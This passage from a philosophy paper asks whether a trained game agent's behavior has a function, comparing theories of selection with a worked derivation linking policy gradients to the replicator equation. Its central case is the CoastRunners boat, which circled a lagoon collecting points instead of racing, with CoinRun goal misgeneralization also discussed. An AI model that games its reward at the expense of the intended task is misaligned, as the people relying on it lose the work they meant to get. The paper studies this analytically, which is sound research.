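This helps the case for a function. If Ringer is right, an explanation of the boat's circling has to include the points that earlier circling earned. If the boat instead circled because it foresaw the points, its expectations would explain the circling, as a person's plans explain an errand, and the history might seem irrelevant.

The comparison with Ringer's dogs fits some algorithms better than others. A training program usually adjusts one network instead of choosing among a hundred. A network like DQN also estimates future reward and uses those estimates to choose its actions, so reward is less external to it than biscuits are to the dogs.

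Ringer also denies that an agent trained in this way will have getting reward as its goal. I think this disagreement with Butlin is mostly about the word "goal". The example is CoinRun, a game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept going right. Training had favored both a rule of heading for the coin and a rule of always going right.

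Ringer means something inside the agent that guides its choices, whereas Butlin means a standard that comes from the agent's history. An agent that runs to the right and misses the coin may follow its learned rule perfectly and still fail by Butlin's standard.

### Whether the differences from natural selection matter

Butlin concedes that the analogy between learning and natural selection is imperfect, since natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, while training modifies a single system. He still thinks learning can create norms, because in both processes the effects of a feature explain why it persists. Both can also build complex adaptations over time and enable systems to achieve results robustly.

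The five elements would not be enough without these further points, because Boorse's hose comes close to having all five. The split in the hose is a feature that a repair would remove. The hose's environment is the laboratory, gas enters it from the supply and escapes through the split, and the gas's effect on the scientist determines whether the split remains. Butlin mentions the hose as an apparent counterexample to Wright and relies on Shea's narrower list instead of offering a general theory that would exclude it.

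Still, his further points separate the boat from the hose. Unlike the split in the hose, which gets no better at disabling scientists, the boat very likely got better at scoring. It also kept scoring through fires and collisions, whereas the leak would end as soon as someone arrived in a gas mask.

Butlin's further reason for confidence is that learning processes themselves have functions, from either evolution or design. A general training algorithm exists to increase whatever reward its user chooses, and the loop did increase it. But OpenAI applied the algorithm to CoastRunners hoping to get a boat that raced, and the loop didn't achieve that. Selected-effects theories are supposed to identify functions without reference to anyone's hopes, so the case for the loop is stronger if it rests only on the history of points the loop earned, as Shea's treatment of the rat with the electric current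 allows.

The remaining difference is between a population and a single network. Suppose OpenAI had started with a thousand networks that varied at random, then repeatedly deleted those with low scores and copied those with high scores until the survivors circled in the lagoon. A selected-effects theorist could hardly deny that their circling had the function of hitting targets. More usually, the training program adjusts one network and calculates which way to change it instead of waiting for a helpful random variation. But in both cases the boat circles now because earlier circling earned points. Someone who grants a function only in the first case would have to hold that copying matters in its own right, as Justine Kingsbury does when she argues that a process without reproduction is sorting rather than selection.

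## The case that a function needs copying

Some philosophers think that selection requires reproduction. On this view, a learned behavior has a direct function only if something in the learning process reproduces and the more successful variants leave more copies. OpenAI's program adjusted a network as the boat played, and it is hard to identify anything in that process that reproduced.

### Selection as repeated copying

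Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to define what evolution, the immune system and learning have in common without making the definition so loose that almost anything fits it. Under their definition, things must make copies of themselves (replication), the copies must differ (variation), and the differences must affect how each copy fares in its surroundings (environmental interaction). Copying and interaction must also alternate, so that a variant's success in one round affects how many copies it leaves in the next.

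The immune system fits this definition well. When a virus is present, cells that make a suitable antibody copy themselves, by dividing, faster than the others. In operant learning, the candidates for copying are behaviors, and the interaction is whatever makes an animal repeat some of them more than others. Hull and colleagues point out that most of this interaction involves the world outside the animal, such as a lever and a food tray, and that it changes the animal's nervous system. They call all three kinds of selection "incredibly wasteful and inefficient" and think this is the main reason selection can produce new and complex things.

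Grantham (2001), in *Do operant behaviors replicate?*, objected that the definition excludes operant learning. It requires things that reproduce and form lineages, and in his view operant behaviors don't reproduce. This view is understandable, because a lever press is over in a second and doesn't divide in two, and if it leads to another press, it does so by changing the rat.

### What counts as a copy

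Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, keeps most of the definition but loosens the requirement of replication. That word suggests very exact copying, and she thinks selection needs only some systematic resemblance between parents and offspring. She then gives three conditions that B must meet to be a copy or descendant of A:

1. B resembles A in some respects.
2. B exists because of A.
3. At least part of the resemblance depends on A, so that B would have been different in those respects if A had been.

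Something can meet all three conditions without being a copy, so the conditions can rule out copying but not establish it. For example, the food someone ate last week gave them the energy to get this week's food, and the two may be alike for that reason, but this week's food isn't a copy of last week's.

Kingsbury insists on copying because a process can favor some things over others without giving any of them a function. Waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones. The hardness of the remaining rocks has no function, because they didn't inherit it from ancestors that it helped to reproduce.

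Her example of operant learning is a pigeon that pecks a button more and more often because pecking it releases food. One behavior seems to multiply at the expense of others, and she concludes that operant conditioning may well be a selection process.

Her hesitation comes from the second condition. One peck may not cause the next, and both may come from the same state inside the pigeon, just as bone marrow makes one red blood cell after another without the later cells being descendants of the earlier ones. But Kingsbury points out that the same objection would apply to hearts. A mother's heart doesn't directly cause her child's heart to exist, and one could say that the two have a common cause. Since hearts are the standard example of things that get their functions from selection, a common cause can't be enough to rule out descent. She leaves the question open because settling it would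 take a more precise account of what a descendant is.

### Which kinds of learning qualify

Kingsbury writes mainly about belief. She considers two ways to develop Papineau's idea that learning gives functions to beliefs about new things, such as protons. In the first, acquiring a belief is a selection process. In the second, acquiring a concept is a selection process, and beliefs get their functions from the concepts they contain.

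She tests the first with the example of a gardener who spends several years learning to grow tomatoes. The gardener plants two varieties in untreated soil and gives up on the one that does worse, then tries the other in more acidic and less acidic soil. More acid helps, so the gardener keeps it, adds nutrients, and finally gets good tomatoes. Each new hypothesis is a modified version of one that partly worked, which looks very much like descent.

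But the winning hypothesis survives without reproducing, because it becomes a belief and the gardener stops modifying it. One could say that each year's planting, or each time the gardener recalls the hypothesis, is a copy of the last, but that raises the problem of the common cause again. Kingsbury allows that some trial-and-error learning may be selection, provided someone can say what reproduces.

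People acquire most of their beliefs in other ways. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may never have considered any other city, so there were no variants to select among. Papineau's example was a child who learns to say "blue" because adults respond well when the child gets the color right. Kingsbury replies that four-month-old infants can tell colors apart, and that children learn words without this kind of feedback.

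The second way does no better. An infant might begin with many ways of grouping objects, then keep some and lose others. Nothing multiplies in this process, so as described it is sorting. She adds that even if concepts did have functions, beliefs would not get functions from them. Suppose parts from several old devices fell together by accident and formed something that could open cans. The blade would still be for cutting and the handle for turning, but the whole would not be for opening cans, because nobody designed it and no process selected it.

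Kingsbury thinks operant conditioning is probably a case of selection and that some trial-and-error learning may be. She rules out learning from what others say or write, and she doubts that concept learning qualifies. The boat's training is much closer to a pigeon's conditioning than to learning about Paris by reading. If OpenAI first trained the network to imitate people, though, that stage would be more like reading, because the network would have learned their moves without trying alternatives.

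### Yesterday's turn and today's turn

Kingsbury doesn't discuss machine learning, but we can apply her conditions to two turns into the lagoon, one made yesterday and one today. The turns are clearly alike, but it is less clear whether yesterday's turn caused today's, and whether today's would have been different if yesterday's had been different.

In the earlier example with a single parameter, the boat turned in with a probability of 10 percent, hit three targets, and afterwards turned in with a probability of 30 percent. If it turns in on its next visit, the chance is about two in three that it would not have done so without the first success. If it had instead gone round the lagoon in the opposite direction and scored just as well, the update would have favored that direction. So early in training, one turn is related to the next much as a parent is to its offspring.

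A single success matters much less later in training. Suppose training has raised the probability that the boat turns in to 99 percent. By the same formula, another turn with the same reward raises it only to about 99.01 percent, and fewer than one in 6,000 of the turns that follow depend on that success. Today's turn then depends on almost nothing from yesterday's turn alone, but on the combined effect of all the earlier turns, which the network's parameters preserve. Once the parameters stop changing, yesterday's turn has no effect on today's. Both come from the same parameters, as red blood cells come from the same marrow.

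Having many parents would not matter in itself, since Millikan allows a family to descend from several models. The comparison with hearts is more of a problem, because a mother's heart and her child's heart belong to one lineage only because her genes were copied, and the boat has nothing that clearly corresponds to this. Its training program replaces the network's numbers with slightly different ones. We could call each new set a copy of the previous one, but the family would then have only one member at a time, with no rivals.

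If OpenAI used many workers, the network had real copies. But in the usual arrangement, each worker receives the latest version of a shared network, regardless of how its own last game went. A good game therefore changes all the later copies, whereas Hull and colleagues require the successful copy to have more offspring than the others.

On a strict reading, then, the fully trained boat's circling probably has no direct function. The case for descent is strongest for the early turns, when the behavior was still rare, and weakens as the loop becomes established.

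### Functions from the mechanism that made the behavior

Those who think a function requires copying can still attribute functions to learned behavior, because Millikan also recognizes derived proper functions. Roloff explains them with Millikan's example of a chameleon. Suppose the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in its skin exists to provide camouflage. Its function is to match the skin to whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than to turn it green or brown. This is a relational function, since it specifies a relation to something and leaves the result open.

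When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism has the function of making the skin green. Millikan calls this an adapted function and calls the leaf the adaptor. If no chameleon has ever had the resulting skin pattern before, the pattern can't have a direct function. But it can have the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which it gets from the mechanism.

In Roloff's definition, a product has an effect as its derived function if:

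1. the producer has the function of making such a product and also the function of bringing about the effect;
2. it brings about the effect by first making the product;
3. it made this product in at least roughly the normal way, meaning the way that explains its past successes.

The second condition prevents a product from inheriting all of its producer's functions. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other.

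Roloff applies the scheme to an octopus learning how to respond to a crab. One connection in its brain leads it to attack, and another leads it to retreat. If it attacks and gets a meal, its brain strengthens the first connection. He thinks the brain probably has an evolved mechanism whose relational function is to strengthen connections that lead to successful behavior. The strengthened connection then has the derived function of causing attacks on crabs. It doesn't need to have been copied from an earlier connection to have this function, and a single meal could be enough to give it one.

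The third condition is deliberately loose. If it were strict, a false belief would have no function, because the mechanisms that form beliefs don't produce false ones in quite the way they produce true ones. Roloff uses the same looseness to answer an objection from Garson and Papineau about addictive drugs. In normal learning, a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections behind the behavior. Drugs such as nicotine release dopamine without that experience, so Garson and Papineau argued that the resulting habit can't get its function from the normal learning mechanism. Roloff thinks the process is close enough to the normal one for the strengthened connections to have derived functions.

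Garson also finds the approach inelegant because it first denies direct functions to things that don't reproduce, then adds a second kind of function to make up for it. Roloff replies that derived functions are only another way of describing relational ones. If the chameleon's mechanism is there to hide the animal by matching its background, then on a green leaf it is there to hide the animal by turning it green, and the second description adds only the leaf. This seems right, but it also means that any doubt about the producer's function extends to the product's, because, as Roloff says, a mechanism with no function can't give one to its product.

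### What the loop would inherit

In the boat's case, the producer is the learning algorithm. The table compares the boat's case with another of Millikan's examples, the dance a honeybee performs after finding nectar. The form of the dance varies with the nectar's location, and other bees follow the dance.

| | The bee's dance | The boat's loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producer | The mechanism in the bee that produces dances | The learning algorithm |
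| Relational function | To produce a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location | To strengthen whatever raises the score it is given |
| Adaptor | Nectar to the southeast | The CoastRunners score, as earned in play |
| Product | This particular dance | The network's tendency to circle |
| Derived function | To send other bees southeast and so bring in nectar | To raise the CoastRunners score |

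If a learning algorithm exists to raise scores by strengthening the behavior that earns them, the tendency to circle inherits the function of raising the score. It has this function even though no program had ever circled in that lagoon before, and whether or not one turn is a copy of another. An occasional error in reading the digits on the screen wouldn't remove the function either, because the third condition is loose. But if an untrained network made the first turn into the lagoon, that turn would have no function, because the algorithm had not yet produced anything.

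This derived function is less specific than a direct one. Suppose the boat had happened to ram another boat just before hitting a target, and the update had strengthened both actions. The algorithm would have produced the tendency to ram in its usual way, so ramming would seem to inherit the function of raising the score even if it added no points. We can use a derived function to say what the trained behavior as a whole is for, but not to separate the actions that earned points from those that were strengthened along with them.

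### Where the algorithm gets its own function

The argument depends on the claim that the algorithm is there to raise the score. Unlike the octopus's brain, a learning algorithm did not evolve by natural selection. Kingsbury mentions that a device such as a can-opener can get its function from design or from selection, and either might apply to an algorithm.

If the loop's function comes from design, it depends on which design we consider. If we consider the design of the general algorithm, the loop inherits the function of raising the score, which it does very well. But OpenAI's researchers also combined an algorithm, a game and a way of reading the score in order to get a boat that could race. If that arrangement is the producer, the loop inherits the function of racing well and fails to perform it.

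One reason to judge the behavior's function by the algorithm is that the algorithm changed the network, responding to points as it was built to. The developers' hope for a racing boat did not directly influence any update. But it did influence their choice of game and reward, and people often take a machine's purpose from those who assembled it rather than those who invented its parts.

Appealing to selection might avoid the question of whose intentions count. Researchers reuse learning algorithms that have worked, either by taking the code or by rewriting it from a published description. This is copying in Millikan's sense, since a different step in the original would have led to a different step in the new version. Variants compete for users, and few people use those that give poor results. Learning algorithms therefore fit Hull and colleagues' definition better than the boat's turns do.

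The remaining question is which effect made people copy the algorithms. Researchers compare algorithms by their scores on benchmarks, and OpenAI had included CoastRunners in one. This suggests that the successful algorithms spread because they raised scores. But in most games, playing as the designers intended also earns a high score, so people may have adopted the algorithms because they produced good players. Sober's distinction applies here as it did to hearts and colored balls, and the way to decide is to look for cases where an algorithm has one effect without the other.

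CoastRunners is such a case. Clark and Amodei blamed a faulty reward function, and Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification of the task. Neither group suggested abandoning the algorithm for raising the wrong number. This is some evidence that people value a learning algorithm for raising the reward it is given and consider it their own responsibility to choose that reward.

It is not very strong evidence, because nobody would keep using an algorithm that raised scores but never produced anything useful. Being useful to the people who run the algorithm may be a further step in the same series, just as carrying oxygen to the tissues is a further step after pumping blood. The loop would then inherit two functions, raising the score and being useful, but perform only the first.

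The algorithm may also lack a history of copying. If OpenAI used a standard algorithm, it probably had many predecessors that researchers kept because of their results. If OpenAI wrote a new one for this project, only its components had such a history, and Kingsbury's can-opener shows that a new device doesn't get a function merely from the functions of its parts. The new algorithm's function would have to come from design, and whether the loop inherited the function of scoring or of racing would depend on which designers we meant.

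## The case that outlasting rivals is enough

Garson thinks that a thing can have a function without ever making copies of itself, if it lasts longer than another thing because of what it does. This is called differential retention. On his generalized selected-effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population. Garson intends his theory to keep every function that the older theories recognize and to add more.

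If he is right, the boat's turns into the lagoon needn't be copies of one another to have a function. It could be enough that the tendency to make those turns outlasted other tendencies because it earned points.

### The octopus and the crab

The example of an octopus learning how to respond to crabs comes from Garson, who adapted it from the biologist J. Z. Young. In the version Roloff quotes, one neuron fires when a crab appears. It connects to two other neurons through two synapses, the junctions by which one neuron affects another. One synapse leads to attack and the other to retreat. At first they are equally strong, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to retreat. It attacks, the crab fights back, and the pain sets off a mechanism that inhibits the attack synapse. After that, the octopus will probably retreat from similar crabs.

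Garson concludes that the retreat synapse has the function of causing retreat from crabs. In his view, this function explains why the synapse is there, since the synapse persisted because it caused retreat. His account also distinguishes the function from anything else the synapse happens to do, and it allows for malfunction, because a damaged synapse would still have the same history.

Defenders of the older theories claim these same advantages for functions that come from copying. Garson mainly argues that anyone who accepts the older theories for these reasons has equally good reason to accept his, and that requiring copies is arbitrary. This argument doesn't depend on synapses being more than superficially similar to organisms. As Roloff notes, Garson concedes that derived functions might do the same job.

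Garson makes the same argument about learning. He suggests that trial and error is best described as keeping one behavioral disposition over another, rather than copying one action from an earlier one. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. The piercing cry then has the function of getting the father's attention, even if no cry is copied from an earlier one.

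The octopus example has a weakness, though, because the retreat synapse hasn't done anything yet when the mechanism inhibits the attack synapse. It is kept only because attacking hurt. After a single encounter, it is hard to see how the synapse could have been kept because it causes retreat, though the claim becomes more plausible after a few successful retreats. The boat is probably a better example in this respect, because it had to enter the lagoon and score before the points could strengthen its tendency to turn in.

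### Synapses that drive out other synapses

Garson also relies on experiments with kittens. In a normal kitten, most neurons in one layer of the visual cortex respond to both eyes. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if a kitten can't see with one eye from birth, within a few months most of these neurons respond only to the other eye. They stay that way even if the kitten can later see with the first eye.

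A kitten deprived of sight in both eyes keeps neurons that respond to both, so disuse alone does not explain why the connections from a deprived eye fail. They fail only when connections from the other eye are active. The researchers inferred that one set of connections drives out the other.

This competition matters because Garson doesn't think that strengthening a connection is enough to create a function. According to Hebb's rule, if one neuron often activates another, both change so that they become more likely to fire together, and no other connection has to lose. Garson thinks that Hebb's rule alone can at most amplify existing functions. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) similarly distinguishes neural selection from neural construction, in which activity forms synapses without any selection among them.

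On Garson's theory, the boat's circling has a function only if it lasted at the expense of something else, so showing that points strengthened it isn't enough.

### Rocks on the beach, in a pile and in a shaker

The standard objection to this theory is Kingsbury's example of eroding rocks. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but a hard rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson has answered the objection in several ways, all based on his requirement that retention take place in a population.

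At first he required only that members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or, for things like synapses, lasting. The rocks on the beach are scattered, so how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. They are therefore not a population, and their hardness has no function.

Karen Neander replied by imagining the rocks in a pile. When waves hit the pile, the rocks grind against each other, and the hard ones help wear down the soft ones. Garson responded with the philosopher John Matthewson's measure of linkage, which is the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. For ten rocks in a pyramid, Garson counts 18 pairs of neighbors out of 45 possible pairs, for a linkage of 0.4. He suggests either requiring a linkage well above 0.5 for a collection to count as a population, or saying that the lower a collection's linkage,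 the less it is like a population.

A referee pointed out that the neurons in one region of the hippocampus would score far lower than the rocks. Garson estimates their linkage at about 0.08. He replies that the relevant population is much smaller and includes only the synapses that compete for the same target. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fiber, but two weeks later only one does. Each fiber has room for only one connection, so when one succeeds, all the others fail.

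But rocks can easily have high linkage too. Roloff mentions a pile of three rocks that all affect one another, which has a linkage of 1. In a review of Garson's book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, Conley (2020) imagines a machine that shakes a container of rocks so hard that they constantly collide. Almost every rock interacts with almost every other, and the hard ones still last longest. Conley suspects that a good definition of a population will have to mention reproduction. That requirement would also explain why biologists don't count two interacting species as one population.

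The philosopher Peter Schulte proposed instead that the rocks lack competition. On his definition, A competes with B if A harms B's chances by behaving in a way that improves its own chances. A hard rock doesn't benefit from grinding down a soft one, and even wears itself down a little. Garson illustrates the idea with two mice running toward the same food pellet. The faster mouse harms the slower one by doing what benefits itself. If it harmed the slower mouse by falling off a ledge and landing on it, the two wouldn't be competing.

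Garson thinks this is nearly right but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool as it drinks harms other animals while helping itself, but it isn't competing with them. Competition requires a limited resource, so that what one animal takes is no longer available to another. Garson also sees no reason to exclude cooperation, since animals can help each other get to the water as well as keep each other away from it.

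In 2024 he therefore redefined a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. Rocks in a shaker damage one another, but they don't use up anything that other rocks need.

### Whether the new definition is arbitrary too

Before this revision, Bourrat (2021) had objected in *Function, persistence, and selection* that Garson was replacing one arbitrary restriction with another. Biologists use the word "population" in several ways, some of which don't require interaction. Bourrat cites Richard Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use. If one strain divides faster, natural selection increases its share even though it takes nothing from the other. The simplest models in population genetics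 also leave out such interactions.

Bourrat would accept that the rocks have the function of resisting erosion but call it uninteresting. Things that persist without multiplying can't spread a useful change, so their improvements don't build up into anything as complex as an eye. He suggests measuring how much change selection has produced and treating function as a matter of degree. A rock's hardness would then have much less of a function than a heart does.

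Garson answers that his definition makes populations independent of anyone's point of view. An ecologist who studies wolves in Idaho has to choose a boundary, but whether two wolves affect each other's access to food doesn't depend on that choice. This matters to him because he wants functions to be independent of people's interests too. He also thinks a definition of function should broadly follow biologists' usage, and biologists don't say that rocks malfunction.

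This is a good reason not to define populations by boundaries on a map, but it doesn't address the bacteria example. On the older theories, whatever makes one strain divide faster could have a function, because it explains why that strain became more common. But the two strains don't affect each other's access to anything scarce, so they are not a population on Garson's new definition. His theory therefore seems to deny a function that the older theories would allow, although he says it keeps every function they allow.

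The phrase "of the same type" also raises a problem. Roloff pointed out that predators compete with their prey in Schulte's sense, and that birds and crabs in an estuary may compete for the same food. Biologists treat these as separate populations, and Garson's phrase is meant to exclude such cases. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, note that Garson's main example of things of the same type is members of the same species, but that he doesn't fully explain what else would count. To explore whether his theory can apply to ecosystems, they treat two ecosystems as the same type if they compete for the same resource.

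Dussault (2026) argues in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* that the phrase fails Garson's purpose, because either its interpretation is arbitrary or it also lets competition between species create functions. Dussault would instead limit functions to processes that involve "selection for service".

### What retention explains

Roloff also objects that retention doesn't explain the same thing as reproduction. Natural selection can explain how stripes spread among zebras, but when nothing reproduces, the less successful things disappear and the collection shrinks. Retention can therefore explain why an individual still exists, but not why a trait spread. It also preserves almost all of an individual's properties together, so Roloff thinks it selects whole individuals rather than traits. He concludes that retention produces at best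 a marginal kind of function.

Garson's own view of natural selection makes this objection harder to dismiss. He doubts that selection can explain why a particular zebra has stripes, and thinks it explains only why stripes occur among zebras at all. But the octopus example requires explaining one synapse in one animal.

For the boat, this difference may not matter much. We want to know why one trained agent circles, and explaining why one tendency lasted seems to be the right kind of answer. Roloff allows that explaining how an individual outlasted its competitors may still have some value, even if it isn't the kind of explanation we want for a zebra's stripes.

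The boat's tendencies also differ from rocks because they can grow. In the earlier single-parameter example, the tendency to turn into the lagoon grew with each success. Roloff discusses a similar case in which some crystals grow faster than others. He leaves open whether this makes the faster-growing crystals' traits more common, since the number of crystals stays the same.

The growth of the circling tendency also makes the boat more interesting by Bourrat's standard. The more often the tendency guides the boat, the more chances the agent has to try small variations on it, so the circling could improve in stages, as it probably did. If function comes in degrees, the circling probably has it to a much higher degree than a rock's hardness does.

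### Connection weights as a population

None of the works described here applies the 2024 definition to a trained network. To apply it to the boat, we first need to decide which things are supposed to have outlasted which others. One possibility is the network's connection weights, which determine how strongly one part of the network affects another, so they look like the closest equivalent of synapses.

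Training changes a network's weights but doesn't normally eliminate any, so no weight literally outlasts another. This alone may not exclude weights, since the octopus's mechanism only inhibits the attack synapse. Garson also writes of synapses becoming stronger or weaker, and perhaps a weakened connection counts as one that the brain has retained less successfully.

But in ordinary training, the weights don't seem to be a population in Garson's sense, because they don't usually compete. They have no fixed total of strength to share, and a single update could raise all of them. In this respect, training resembles Hebb's rule, which Garson says doesn't create functions by itself. The connections would compete for places if the designers kept only a fixed number of them and repeatedly deleted the weakest.

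### Action tendencies as a population

The boat's tendencies to act are a better candidate, and Garson includes psychological dispositions among the things that can outlast one another. At the mouth of the lagoon, the boat either turns in or drives past. When the probability of turning in rises from 10 percent to 55 percent, the probability of driving past falls from 90 percent to 45 percent. This is a little like what happened to the kittens, since driving past becomes less likely only because turning in did well.

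The fact that the two tendencies' probabilities add up to 100 percent doesn't show that they compete for a limited resource, because shares of anything add up to 100 percent. Suppose a beach has 50 hard rocks and 50 soft ones, and half the soft ones wear away. The hard rocks' share rises from 50 percent to 67 percent, even though they didn't compete with the soft ones or take anything from them.

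The single-parameter example makes the problem worse. One number determines both probabilities, so the gain for turning in and the loss for driving past are the same change described in two ways, and neither can cause the other. The fixed total of probability is therefore a mathematical constraint, not a resource in Garson's sense.

The tendencies do, however, share the opportunity to steer the boat. Each time the boat reaches the lagoon, it can turn in or drive past, but not both. This affects which tendency lasts if the agent learns only from its own play, because driving past can then earn points only when the boat actually does it. As the boat turns in more often, there are fewer chances for driving past to earn points and become common again. The same is true of a network like DQN. Its estimates of future reward don't have to add up to a fixed total, but it can still take only one action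 at a time.

Garson has good reason to count an opportunity to act as a resource, even if it isn't one in the way that food or water is. Garson's own examples seem to depend on this. The octopus's two synapses share control over what the octopus does when it meets a crab, and nothing in the example suggests that they compete for nutrients. Likewise, the infant can't give a piercing cry and a soft one at the same moment. If opportunities to act don't count, it is hard to see how either example meets the 2024 definition.

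It is less clear that the boat's tendencies are individuals. Scientists can count synapses, but the number of tendencies depends on how finely someone describes the steering. Turning in could be one tendency, or several that differ in angle and speed. Garson wanted populations that don't depend on anyone's point of view, but a population of tendencies would depend on the description chosen.

The game's controls help to some extent. At each step the program chooses from a fixed set of key presses, which is the same however we describe the boat's path. Choosing one key press excludes all the others, so their linkage is 1. The key presses are also responses by the same network to the same image, so it is reasonable to call them the same type. Garson groups synapses similarly, counting only those that compete for the same target.

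But a lap of the lagoon takes many key presses, each made in a different situation. On this approach the loop belongs to many small populations, and its function would have to come from all of them together. If we instead treat the loop as one individual and racing as its rival, they compete for time in the game, because the boat can't race while it is circling the lagoon.

Dussault and Bouchard think Garson's definition implies that rivals must exist at the same time. So the loop can have outlasted racing only if the agent had both tendencies at some point in training, which is likely only if it began by imitating people. But even if the agent never learned to race, the loop would have a function on Garson's theory if it outlasted the agent's other ways of driving because of the points.

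The loop therefore has a fairly good claim to a function under the 2024 definition, but the definition may be too generous. Suppose a river splits into two channels. The deeper one carries more water, which cuts it deeper still, while the other slowly fills with silt. The channels are of the same type, and water that flows down one isn't available to the other. The deeper channel lasts because it carries water, so Garson's definition seems to make carrying water its function. But hardly anyone would say that the silted channel had malfunctioned.

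Dussault's proposal might exclude the river. If "selection for service" means keeping something because of what it does for the keeper, then nothing selects the river channel in this way. The boat's loop is harder to judge. It raised the score, and because the training program strengthened whatever did so, raising the score could count as a service. But if the service had to be useful to OpenAI's researchers, the loop didn't provide it.

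## Whether a policy update is a form of selection

Biologists often describe natural selection with the replicator equation, which gives how fast a type's share of a population grows or shrinks. In simple cases, a program that learns from reward follows the same equation, so the comparison between training and selection is more exact here than it was with rats and octopuses. But the equation only tracks changes in share, and theories of function disagree about how a share has to grow for a behavior to gain a function.

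### From reward to the replicator equation

Suppose the boat faces the same choice again and again, and each possible behavior *i* has a number η_i, called its logit. The policy turns the logits into probabilities by a rule called softmax, which is the usual last step in a network that chooses among a fixed set of actions:

p_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j)

Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. A behavior becomes more probable only if its logit rises faster than the average, where the average counts each behavior in proportion to its probability:

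dp_i/dt = p_i (dη_i/dt − Σ_j p_j dη_j/dt)

If each logit rises at a rate equal to r_i, the reward that its behavior earns, and r̄ is the average reward, this becomes

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. In biology, p_i is a type's share of the population and r_i is its reproduction rate. The share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far r_i exceeds the average.

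The ordinary policy gradient doesn't quite do this. By the update formula given earlier, choosing behavior *i* raises its logit by α r_i (1 − p_i), and choosing some other behavior *j* lowers it by α r_j p_i. If we weight these changes by how often the boat makes each choice, add them up and leave out α, the logit changes on average at the rate

dη_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

The extra p_i is there because the program learns about a behavior only when the boat tries it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and notes that it is similar but not identical to the replicator equation.

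A variant called the natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. Both methods move the policy in the direction that most improves the average reward for a given step size, but the plain gradient measures step size by how far the logits move, and the natural gradient by how much the probabilities change. The logit of a rare behavior can move a long way with little effect on the probabilities, so the natural gradient moves it further. The logits then change at the rate r_i − r̄, which gives the replicator equation.

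The plain gradient is still closely related to the replicator equation. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues prove that a plain gradient step can be obtained by taking one small replicator step to get target probabilities, then moving the parameters slightly toward them.

The match has limits in the other direction too, because natural selection does not always follow a gradient. According to *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020), the replicator equation does so only in special cases. When a type's success depends on which other types are common, as in rock-paper-scissors, the types' shares of the population can cycle without anything improving. This doesn't happen with a single choice and fixed rewards.

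### A loop worth 1.2 and a finish worth 1.0

Suppose the boat can either loop, for a reward of 1.2, or finish the race, for a reward of 1.0. These numbers are illustrative. Their ratio matches the 20 percent by which the real boat outscored human players, but nobody has published what it earned from each behavior during training.

If p is the probability of looping, the average reward is 1 + 0.2p, and looping beats it by 0.2(1 − p). The replicator equation therefore gives

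dp/dt = 0.2 p(1 − p)

With the plain gradient, the logit for looping rises at 0.2p(1 − p) and the logit for finishing falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 0.4p(1 − p). To turn this into a change in probability, we multiply by p(1 − p) again:

dp/dt = 0.4 p²(1 − p)²

When the boat loops 1 percent of the time, the plain gradient changes that rate about 50 times more slowly than the replicator equation does. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about 46 units of time under the replicator equation and about 541 under the plain gradient. The units are arbitrary, since a larger step size would shorten both times, but the curves also have different shapes. The plain gradient takes about 237 units to go from 1 to 10 percent, 66 to go from 10 to 90 percent, and 237 to go from 90 to 99 percent.

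This would matter most if OpenAI's agent began by imitating people, because looping would then have been rare at first. Hennes and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a coin-matching game in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, plain gradient updates have made tails so improbable that the player is slow to learn that tails now wins.

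The two methods also differ when two behaviors earn the same reward. Suppose the boat circles clockwise 20 percent of the time and anticlockwise 10 percent, each for a reward of 1.2, and otherwise finishes the race for 1.0. The replicator equation keeps the two loops at a ratio of two to one, so they reach 66 and 33 percent by the time finishing has fallen to 1 percent. With the plain gradient, they reach about 92 and 7 percent at that point. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among behaviors that share the highest reward, the plain gradient widens any lead that one has at the start. So a boat that circles because of the reward might almost always go clockwise because of an accident early in its training, even though clockwise circles never earned more than anticlockwise ones.

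A single repeated choice also leaves out the sequence of situations the boat goes through. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) treats the case of many situations, where the natural gradient updates the policy in each situation separately. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the total reward expected if the agent takes that action and then continues with its current policy. There is in effect one replicator equation for the mouth of the lagoon, another for the first bend inside it, and so on. These equations depend on one another, because turning into the lagoon is worth little until the boat has learned to time its circle. The value of turning in would have risen as the boat got better at circling, which a fixed reward of 1.2 can't represent.

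The replicator equation also can't introduce a new behavior, because a behavior with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the boat built up its loop in stages, as it probably did, the equation could describe how each improvement spread but not where it came from. Biologists fill this gap by adding mutation to the basic equation.

### One law for populations and single networks

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Frank derives natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods from one equation, which George Price published in 1970.

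Price's equation divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Σ_i Δq_i θ_i + Σ_i q′_i Δθ_i

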